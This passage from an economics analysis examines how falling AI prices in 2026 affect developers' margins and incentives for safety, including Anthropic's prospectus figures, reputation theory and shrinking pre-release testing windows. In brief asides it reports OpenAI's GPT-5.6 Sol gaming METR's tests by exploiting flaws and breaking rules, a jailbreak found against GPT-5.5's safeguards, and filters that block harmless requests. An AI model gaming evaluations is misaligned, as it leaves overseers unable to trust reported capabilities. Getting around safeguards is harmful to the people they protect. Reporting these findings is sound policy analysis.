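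So the size of a closed developer's lead matters more to it than how much cheaper computing gets. This assumes that hosts and developers have similar costs. A developer with more efficient software earns more than the example suggests, and one with expensive chips earns less.

Few American businesses seem to buy open-weight models directly. Only 3.6 percent of the firms on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. The logic is sound, because customers have little reason to leave a closed developer that cuts its price to match. But open-weight models would also have a low share if they had little effect on prices. The 3.6 percent figure may also understate their use, since it is a share of firms, not tokens, and could miss open-weight models inside other products. The coding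 tool Cursor, for instance, built its Composer 2.5 model on one of Moonshot's. 金融界's *AI价格战升温* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that companies are increasingly giving some of their tasks to cheap Chinese open-weight models.

The pattern of price cuts is better evidence for the ceiling. DeepSeek released its small V4 Flash model in April at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Between June and September, OpenAI cut the input price of Luna, its closest equivalent, by 90 percent. Luna then cost less than DeepSeek's April price for input, though not for output. Fable, which had no close open-weight substitute, kept its list price. The deepest cuts thus came among cheaper models, where open-weight models compete best. Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic could explain cuts at any level, but not why they were deepest there.

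### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, including Fable, Opus and Sonnet, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. Its first amended prospectus, dated November 2, made it possible to check whether falling prices had squeezed its margins. The results below cover the second and third quarters of 2026 and come mostly from Sacra's reporting.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
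| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of that expense | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Revenue left after that expense | $6.0 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash donations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The company also cited a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

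Price cuts played a smaller part. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that money back raises revenue per dollar of compute from $1.72 to $1.78, still well below the earlier $2.08.

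The same adjustment gives a rough breakdown of the fall in the adjusted margin. If the $600 million were added back and costs stayed the same, the margin would have been about 18 percent instead of 15, so the price cuts lowered it by about 3 percentage points. Compute costs lowered it by about 8 points, since even at the old prices they would have grown from 48 to 56 percent of revenue. Other costs, such as salaries, grew more slowly than revenue, which raised the margin by about 7 points and left a net fall of 4.

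The 8 points of margin lost to compute equal about $1.4 billion. The higher price of short-term capacity explains the whole amount if Anthropic rented hardly any of it in the second quarter and if it cost about 40 percent more than long-term capacity. If the price difference was smaller, Anthropic must also have used more computing per dollar of sales.

That would not necessarily make its service less profitable, because the compute expense includes more than serving customers. Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute therefore does not establish a gross margin. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) explains that Anthropic arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and rents short-term capacity when customers or its own researchers need more. Heavy research use in a quarter can therefore make margins appear to fall even if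 each sale earns as much as before.

The $600 million is also an imperfect measure of what the price war cost. It may be too high because lower prices brought in some usage that Anthropic would not otherwise have had, or too low because it leaves out customers who moved to OpenAI or traded down to a cheaper Claude model. Revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and lost customers could be part of the reason. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers other explanations, including users' dislike of recent Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a seasonal dip.

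The third quarter ended on September 30, when Opus 5.5 had been on sale for nine days and the cheaper Fable 5.1 for a month, so most of the effect of Anthropic's own September price cuts falls in the fourth quarter. Anthropic attributes Opus 5.5's price to lower costs, which will also appear in that quarter's results.

The third quarter looks less alarming when compared with the previous year. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $2.5 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts revenue per dollar of compute at less than 70 cents in the fourth quarter of 2025, about $1.40 in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.08 in the second. The third-quarter figure of $1.72 was below that peak but higher than in any earlier quarter, after prices for a given level of capability had fallen several-fold.

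In dollars, Anthropic had more to spend. Its revenue left after paying for compute grew by $1.1 billion from the second quarter to the third, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months. It also has money that doesn't depend on margins, including about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) then proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before expenses.

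### The missing evidence on OpenAI

OpenAI cut its prices more deeply than Anthropic, so its accounts would be a better test, but it is still private and has not published comparable ones. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, told a conference in September that enterprise revenue had grown 32 percent from June to July, according to Roytburg. That growth came before the Luna cut took effect, and revenue growth does not show whether margins rose or fell.

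吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, relays market reports that OpenAI had lowered the target for its new funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The lower targets are weak evidence of a margin squeeze. Investors worried about thin margins might demand a lower valuation, but technology stocks had also fallen and data centers had become more expensive to finance.

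OpenAI's margins might have held up if its costs fell as fast as it suggests, but they might equally have collapsed, with investors paying for the discounts. Anthropic's results don't show which happened, because Anthropic charged nearly twice as much per token and did not have to match every price cut.

### Fixed compute bills

The contracts that developers have signed for future computing are a larger threat to margins. By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that comes due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Tully found that 70 percent of the $630 billion in the largest contracts could not be canceled. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) warns that these bills could put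 heavy pressure on margins if demand slows, because customers are free to leave.

Such contracts also change how a developer sets prices. In the third quarter, Anthropic was short of capacity, and serving more customers meant renting expensive chips, which gives a company a reason to keep prices up. If demand falls short of the capacity a company has reserved, it still has to pay for the idle chips. Using them to serve one more customer costs little beyond electricity, so almost any price is better than no sale. Several developers with spare capacity could push prices down until they covered the electricity but not the lease, even if computing had stopped getting cheaper.

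## How a shrinking margin changes the reward for safety

A developer with plenty of cash may still cut back on safety if the work isn't profitable. Buyers can test a model's speed and coding skill before they sign up, but they can't easily tell how carefully its developer looked for dangers. Economists studied this kind of problem long before AI. In their theory, a company keeps up hidden quality because it would lose future profit if customers caught it cheating. If margins shrink, the company has less future profit to lose, so its incentive to keep up that quality weakens.

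### Why hidden quality needs a margin

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises. They assumed that managers care only about money and that buyers share what they learn, so a company that cheats one customer loses them all. In a perfectly competitive market, this threat doesn't prevent cheating. The price only just covers the cost of good quality, so a seller makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers expect to be cheated and pay only for the lowest quality, so the better product disappears.

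The remedy is a price above cost, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how high the price has to be. If careful work costs c per unit, the worst product a seller could get away with costs c₀, and the interest rate is r, the price p must satisfy

p ≥ c + r × (c − c₀)

Suppose careful work costs $6, careless work costs $4, and the interest rate is 10 percent a year. A seller who does careless work saves $2 once. For careful work to be at least as profitable, the price must be at least $6.20, because earning 20 cents a year indefinitely is also worth $2 today.

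A seller can earn this kind of margin without being a monopolist. In Shapiro's model, a new company must sell good products at the price of bad ones until buyers trust it, and its later margin only makes up for that early loss.

The margin has to be larger when buyers are slow to notice bad quality. Shapiro mentions safety features as something buyers may find hard to judge even after buying the product. If buyers have only a one-in-four chance each year of discovering bad quality, the 10 percent interest rate has the same effect as a 40 percent rate, and the required margin rises from 20 cents to 80. If they always find out, but only after four years, the required margin is about 93 cents.

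### What a falling margin does to the reward

These calculations assume that the margin stays the same every year. To see what happens when it falls, let m be this year's margin after paying for safety, on sales of one unit. The margin per unit then falls by a share g each year, while the number of units sold grows by a share h. Next year's profit is m × q, where q = (1 − g)(1 + h), and the profit of the year after is m × q². Discounting each year at the rate r and adding them up gives the value today of all future profit:

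V = m × q / (1 + r − q)

The formula holds as long as q is below 1 + r. A company that would lose all its customers by cutting corners keeps up its safety work if V is greater than what it would save this year. With m = 1 and r = 10 percent, the results are:

| Margin per unit | Units sold | Value of future profit | Margin needed today to outweigh a $1 saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | Constant | 10 | $0.10 |
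| Falls 40% a year | Constant | 1.2 | $0.83 |
| Falls 40% a year | Grow 50% a year | 4.5 | $0.22 |
| Falls 40% a year for three years, then constant | Constant | 2.6 | $0.38 |

A company with a steady margin stands to lose ten times its current yearly profit by cheating. If its margin falls by 40 percent a year, it stands to lose only 1.2 times that profit, so the reward for honesty shrinks by 88 percent. Sales growth restores part of the reward, and growth of about 67 percent a year would restore all of it. Klein and Leffler note that a company expecting demand to grow needs a smaller margin to stay honest.

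If sales doubled every year while the margin fell by 40 percent, q would be 1.2 and the formula would no longer apply, because the sum would grow without limit. No company can grow like that forever, but five years of such growth would be worth 6.5, compared with 3.8 for five years of steady profit.

The 40 percent figure is only an illustration, and the fall in AI prices can't be used in its place because costs have fallen too. Anthropic's revenue after paying for compute rose by 18 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, despite its price cuts. By that rough measure, its q was above 1 and it had more to lose than before by disappointing its customers. But one quarter is too little evidence to settle what investors should expect for the next ten years.

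The saving from cutting corners may also change. If cheaper computing lowers the cost of safety work as fast as it lowers margins, the balance between the two stays the same. If the cost of safety work doesn't change while total profit keeps falling, V eventually falls below that cost. Klein and Leffler show that trust breaks down when everyone knows which year will be a company's last. The company has no reason to be honest that year, so buyers won't pay for quality then. That removes the reason to be honest in the year before, and so on back to the present. Trust can survive if buyers know that the company will eventually stop selling but don't know when.

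### Why an accounting loss can be misleading

The margin in the formula is the price minus the costs a company could avoid if the customer left. This margin can be much larger than the one in the company's accounts. Klein and Leffler point out that equipment a company can't resell works like collateral, because its value depends on keeping customers.

Suppose a developer charges $6.50 for a unit that costs $6, of which $5 is rent for chips under a contract it can't cancel. Its accounts show a margin of 50 cents. But if the customer leaves and the chips sit idle, the developer loses $6.50 of revenue and saves only $1, so it is $5.50 worse off. If it can rent the chips to someone else, it loses less.

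Developers' huge computing contracts may therefore give them more reason to keep customers happy, even as the contracts reduce reported profits. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) reached a related result, that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality. The contracts stop having this effect when a company is close to bankruptcy, because its owners then have little left to lose.

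Another of the theory's predictions fits AI less well. Klein and Leffler predict that buyers will treat a very low price as a warning and refuse to buy, since a seller with no margin has no reason to be honest. In 2026, many AI customers moved toward cheaper models instead. They may have had other reasons to trust the developers, or the models may have been cheap because they cost less to run. Or customers may care little about safety they can't observe, in which case even a large margin would not reward developers for providing it.

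### Harms that drive away no customers

The theory works only if harm makes customers leave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of intimate images that someone makes with AI without the consent of the person shown. The customer has no reason to leave because he got what he asked for. The victim has good reason to object but isn't a customer and so can't respond by leaving.

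For harms like this, whether future profit is worth 10 or 1.2 hardly matters, because causing the harm doesn't put that profit at risk. Bad publicity may drive away some other customers, especially businesses, in which case a shrinking margin does weaken the incentive to invest in safety. If customers don't react, there is no market reward for falling margins to reduce. But falling margins could still leave the developer with less money for safety work it does for other reasons, such as its managers' own concern about the risk.

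Harm that nobody can trace to a particular model has a similar effect. The recipient of a fraudulent email can't tell which company's AI wrote it. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers can't identify the maker of a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. If five equally large developers share the loss, the careless one bears only a fifth of it, and the other four bear the rest however careful they were. The amount the careless developer has at stake falls from 10 to 2 if margins are steady, and from 1.2 to 0.24 if they fall by 40 percent a year.

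### Companies too poor to pay for the damage

Liability can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. Lawyers call someone who can't pay in full "judgment proof". Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a party with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, and so takes too little care.

Suppose a $2 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would prevent $10 million of expected harm, five times its cost. But a company with $100 million can't lose more than that, so the safeguard would reduce its expected payments by only $1 million. A company that must pay for every accident it causes would need at least $200 million for the safeguard to be worth buying.

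The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which excuses anyone who took proper care. The safeguard then removes the company's entire 2 percent risk of having to pay, so it is worth buying for a company with $100 million in assets. Shavell also found that companies with few assets have less reason to buy insurance. A party with $30,000 in assets that buys $100,000 of coverage spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses it would never have had to pay.

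*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability. Whether less profitable companies are generally less safe is a separate empirical question, because a company can have thin margins and large assets.

A company with as much cash as Anthropic could pay all but an enormous judgment. Smaller companies are much more likely to face a judgment they can't pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal advice as a classic case of this problem, because many of the companies selling it are young and have little money.

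Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The case shows how little the victims of a large accident might be able to collect, even from a well-known AI company. It is not evidence that a lack of assets made Character.AI careless, because the company blamed its bankruptcy on high development costs.

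Falling margins make this problem worse because a company with lower profits builds up fewer assets, and its owners give up less future profit if it goes bankrupt. High margins would not solve it completely. *The Judgement Proof Opportunity* finds that market power never fully offsets the harm from companies that can't pay, as it can with common kinds of pollution.

### When business customers pay for safety

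*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, is more optimistic. In Tsoy's model, the businesses that use an AI system bear the losses from its mistakes, and they know how much safety work its provider has done before they agree on a price. One of Tsoy's examples is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots run on the same language model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

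The provider first decides how much safety data to collect for training the model. It then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for travelers. An agency keeps adding data until the total reaches a target:

target = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the part of accident costs that more data could remove, β is how quickly those costs fall as the data grow, A is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its unit cost, and λ is the price of one more piece of data. With β = 1, the target amount of safety data is the square root of b × A / λ, so the target doubles when b quadruples. If the provider's own work already reaches the target, the agencies add no data.

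Competition gives each agency an extra reason to invest in safety. Fewer accidents lower its costs, which lets it win customers from the other agencies. The industry as a whole doesn't gain when customers switch, so the agencies invest more than they would to maximize their joint profit.

Adding competitors doesn't necessarily increase safety, because it also leaves each agency with fewer sales and so less to gain from making each sale safer. The table applies Tsoy's formulas with β = 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical.

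| Competing agencies | Safety target of each agency (two agencies = 100) | Excess over the level best for joint profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 15% |
| 5 | 83 | 53% |
| 10 | 67 | 100% |

With ten agencies, each aims for twice the level of safety that would maximize their joint profit, but only two thirds of the level it would aim for with a single competitor. Joint profit is also a low standard, because it leaves out harm to travelers and outsiders that the industry doesn't pay for.

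The provider may invest too little even by that standard. Safety work on the shared model benefits every agency, but the provider receives only the share of the benefit it can win in bargaining over fees. If it gets half, it will turn down some work that is worth more to the agencies than it costs. This lowers the total only when the agencies rely entirely on the provider, because agencies that are still adding safety data of their own make up the shortfall.

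In this model, a lower unit cost generally leads to more safety. Cheaper computing lets the agencies sell more, which makes a given cut in accidents per thousand bookings worth more to them. Suppose production and computing costs together fall from 50 to 40 percent of the highest price any traveler would pay. The agencies' sales then rise by a fifth, and with β = 1 their safety target rises by about 10 percent.

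A price war among providers would also hurt safety less than Klein and Leffler's theory implies. Tsoy argues that rival providers would push down the fee but leave safety investment unchanged. If a safer model is worth $2 more to an agency and the provider gets half of that, the provider earns an extra $1 for safety whether its basic fee is $10 or $3. In Klein and Leffler's theory, buyers learn about quality only after they have paid, so a seller's incentive to stay honest depends on its whole future margin, which a price war would shrink.

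Which theory fits better depends on what customers can check. During a trial, a travel agency can count its chatbot's wrong answers about refunds, and it can pay more for a model that gives fewer. It would find it much harder to learn whether the provider skipped a month of testing.

Even in Tsoy's model, fees can do harm if they are too low to cover the provider's costs and drive it out of the market. Agencies that switch to an open-weight model also generally end up with less total safety, because no provider in that part of the analysis pays for additional safety work.

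Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. These become steadily rarer with more training data, and they cost money to the businesses that use the AI system. A catastrophe might come without smaller failures to learn from, do more damage than any company could pay for, and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A travel agency, for example, has little reason to pay its provider to test whether the same system could help someone build a biological weapon.

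## How short product lives raise the cost of testing before release

A developer that spends another month testing a finished model gives up a month of sales. That month matters more for a model that would have sold for three months than for one that would have sold for a year. Falling prices could therefore give even a developer with healthy margins a reason to test less, if they shorten the time in which each new model earns those margins.

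### The share of sales a delay costs

Suppose a rival will overtake a model on a fixed date, and the model sells evenly until then and not at all afterward. If it could have been on sale for T weeks and its developer holds it back for d weeks, then

share of lifetime sales lost = d / T

A four-week delay costs about 8 percent of lifetime sales for a model with a one-year life (4/52), and about 31 percent for one with a three-month life (4/13). Gross profit falls by the same share if the cost of serving customers is proportional to sales. The cost of training the model stays the same, so the developer has to recover it from a smaller gross profit.

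In practice, sales are rarely spread evenly over time. The table shows what a four-week delay costs under different sales patterns, assuming in each case that a rival overtakes the model after three months.

| Sales over the three months | Lost to a four-week delay |
| --- | --- |
| Triple because the whole market is growing | 20% |
| Stay even | 31% |
| Fall by two thirds as cheaper models appear | 43% |
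| Build up steadily from zero after release, as customers switch | 52% |

The third pattern most closely matches Roodman and Bye's finding that a new capability gets cheaper fastest at first. In that pattern, a delay removes the weeks when the developer could have charged the most. In the last pattern, a late model has to build its customer base from zero, and the rival arrives before sales reach the level they otherwise would have.

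### What makes a delay cheaper

Rivals test their models too, so when they overtake a model depends partly on how long they test. If the rival in the even-sales example takes two extra weeks, the loss falls from 31 to 15 percent. If every developer waits four weeks, each model keeps its full three months on the market. Each developer then loses little more than the interest on money that arrives four weeks late, which is less than 1 percent at a rate of 10 percent a year. Proposals to slow releases jointly appeal to developers commercially largely for this reason.

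Some customers stay when a better model appears, because switching takes effort or they have signed a contract. If half the sales continue for nine months after the rival's release, a four-week delay costs the developer 12 percent of the model's total sales instead of 31 percent. But customers who sign up with a rival during the delay may be just as slow to leave that rival.

The developer also keeps selling its previous model while it tests the new one. If the old model earns three quarters as much, the delay costs only the remaining quarter of four weeks' sales, or about 8 percent of the new model's lifetime total. If a model's life ends when the developer releases its next one, adding four weeks of testing to every model pushes the release schedule back only once, and releases then come as often as before. But the developer stays four weeks further behind its rivals than it would have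 been without the added testing.

Finally, testing can start before training ends. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable that Anthropic offers only to vetted customers. METR (2026) dates its observations to September 23, nearly seven weeks before it published them on November 9, so the testing probably delayed the release very little.

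The snapshot used in early testing may differ from the released product. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a general way around them after six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the fix. But the institute could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A check on the final safeguards has to happen after the model is finished and before it is released, so a short product life puts the most pressure on this kind of testing.

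### How long models stay ahead

The best estimate of what a model earns before its successor arrives is for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from August 7 to December 11, 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) uses press reports on OpenAI's finances to estimate that the company took in about $6 billion over those 18 weeks and spent about $4 billion on computing to serve its users, leaving a gross profit of around $2 billion. That was less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. The paper attributes GPT-5's short time as flagship to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

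On these figures, OpenAI earned about $110 million of gross profit a week. Releasing GPT-5 four weeks later would have cost it at most about $440 million, or 22 percent of the total. The true loss would have been much smaller, because the figures cover everything OpenAI sold, and most ChatGPT subscribers would presumably have kept paying while they waited. Sevilla and colleagues also expect some models to stay relevant longer than GPT-5 did.

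Release dates are a cruder measure but cover more models. The dates below come mostly from company announcements, including Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) and *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026), and from compilations such as the one in Maier's *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026).

| Model and successor | Dates | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 14 months |
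| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | August to December 2025 | 18 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 | April to July 2026 | 11 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra | July to September 2026 | 8 weeks |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4 | March 2024 to May 2025 | 14 months |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | November 2025 to February 2026 | 10 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | February to April 2026 | 10 weeks |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | April to May 2026 | 6 weeks |
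| Opus 4.8 to 5 | May to July 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | July to September 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Mythos 5 to 5.1 | June to September 2026 | 12 weeks |
| Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 | September to November 2026 | 10 weeks |
| **Google** | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | November 2025 to February 2026 | 13 weeks |

The early intervals overstate how long a model stayed ahead. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4. Even so, the typical interval has shrunk from many months to two or three. Google's cheaper models have followed a similar pattern. Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available on May 19, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Eighteen weeks later, Google was selling versions 3.7 and 3.8.

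Anthropic was already releasing Opus models every six to ten weeks before the price war began in July 2026. Opus 5.5 came nine weeks after Opus 5, within that range, so the price war did not visibly speed up Opus releases. OpenAI's most recent interval between releases is its shortest, but one interval is weak evidence of a trend.

The time between releases also differs from the time a model can earn a good margin. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on most benchmarks three weeks later, though Fable cost two and a half times as much per token. Anthropic kept the customers who switched because both models were its own, but they paid a lower price. An older model may instead lose little of its value when its successor appears, if developers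 now release small improvements that they would once have saved for a bigger launch.

### How much time outside testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but now had days, sometimes less than a week. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

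Public documents allow a partial check. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects statements about outside testers' access, mostly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. An AI model compiled the list, and a person spot-checked it. The table combines part of the list with METR's reports from September 2026.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
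| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruited from 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 2 to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
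| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (biological risks) | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
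| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The list leaves out every model whose developer did not disclose the length of testing, and it does not include the length of in-house testing. It supports the Financial Times on the contrast with GPT-4. The Decoder says testers had only days to evaluate o3, but METR had at least two weeks, so testers of the same model were apparently given different amounts of time.

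Most of the drop in testing time happened by September 2024. Since then, testing time has varied between three working days and three weeks, with no steady decline. METR's access periods have, if anything, grown longer. METR had about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ten business days with each of the two Claude models in September 2026. Its access to OpenAI's models went from about a week in late 2024 and early 2025 to two or three weeks later in 2025.

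Shorter product lives can explain only part of the change since GPT-4. The time until the next flagship fell from 14 months for GPT-4 to 18 weeks for GPT-5, a factor of about 3.4. Testing fell from six months to three weeks, a factor of almost nine. The comparison is rough, because the six months cover OpenAI's whole effort on GPT-4 and the three weeks cover only METR's work on GPT-5. But if OpenAI had kept testing at the same share of a model's life, GPT-5 would have had almost eight weeks of testing.

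Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is considered appropriate for most serious risks. Of the models in the table released since mid-2024, only GPT-5 may have met that standard, because METR received the first version of it four weeks before release. If a model lasts 60 days, as Opus 5 did, 20 business days of testing after training would cost almost half of its lifetime sales under the simple formula, and ten would cost almost a quarter. Developers therefore have a strong reason to run as much of this testing as possible on early versions.

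### What testers can learn in that time

A short testing window can leave too little time to reach firm conclusions. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had less than two weeks between its first access to Claude Opus 4.6 and the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time.

More testing time would not solve every problem. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, so its score depended heavily on how METR (2026) counted those attempts.

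Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that capabilities are advancing much faster than Anthropic's formal testing procedures. When a model passes every test, the developer can no longer tell how far beyond the threshold it is. Testing can therefore become less informative even if it takes the same number of days, and the table would not show this because it measures only days.

Testers depend on developers for access as well as time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without its usual restrictions, and to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Such access can make ten days more useful than a month with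 the model alone, though the developer's right of review makes the published result less independent.

### When a rival releases without safeguards

Developers' safety frameworks set out which tests and safeguards a model needs before release. Under some frameworks, one company's hasty release can lead others to loosen their own requirements. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

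The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the danger if a rival's unprotected model already posed it. Companies revise these frameworks often, so either clause may have changed since.

Such a clause limits the cost of delay, because a developer that would otherwise have to hold a model back for months while it builds a safeguard can release sooner once a rival has released a model without one. A price cut alone would not trigger either clause. Falling costs could do so indirectly, because when more companies can afford to build a high-risk system, it is more likely that one of them will release it without safeguards.

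### The testing of Opus 5.5

Price competition may not always shorten testing. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in the middle of the price war, and Nolan reports that the company said the model had undergone its most rigorous alignment testing to date.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. METR and another outside group, Frontier Design, tested the model before release. Opus 5.5 also got the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios.

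A developer can broaden its testing without delaying the release by running many more automated scenarios in parallel. METR had no more time with this model than with Mythos 5.1, and METR (2026) did not try to assess the model's alignment, so the main support for the claim about rigor is Anthropic's own account.

Anthropic's choice of safeguards is better evidence, because it could cost the company sales. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It was still trying to make its filters block fewer harmless requests. Customers annoyed by such blocks can go to a competitor, yet Anthropic accepted that risk on the day it cut its price. The *System Card* also reports less flattering results. For example, when tested as an agent without those extra safeguards,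 Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Anthropic also had reasons for caution that had nothing to do with prices. Three weeks earlier, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its chief executive had also just called for slower development of frontier AI, so a careless release would have been embarrassing. Opus 5.5 is a good counterexample to the idea that a price war must reduce testing, though Anthropic might still have tested it for longer without one.

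### Falling prices or rising capability

A new model can shorten the life of an older one by being better or cheaper. It is usually both, because quality-adjusted prices fall mainly through the release of better models, as Zhu found. When such a model appears, a rival faces a more capable competitor and a lower quality-adjusted price on the same day. If the rival then rushes its own release, observers can't tell from the date alone whether it was reacting to the capability or the price.

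People's stated motives are more informative. The sources in the Financial Times report talked about keeping pace with rivals' releases, and accounts of that report don't mention prices. This fits a race to be first better than it fits pressure from shrinking margins, although a company might want to be first because it can charge the most for a new capability in the early weeks.

Unlike a price cut, a rise in capability also affects how much testing a model needs. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 came out six days after Opus 5.5, at the same list price as its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), it was the first Sonnet model to launch with cybersecurity safeguards like those on the company's most capable models, because its hacking abilities had become comparable to those of Opus 5. Rising capability can therefore require more checks while leaving a model less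 time to earn back their cost.

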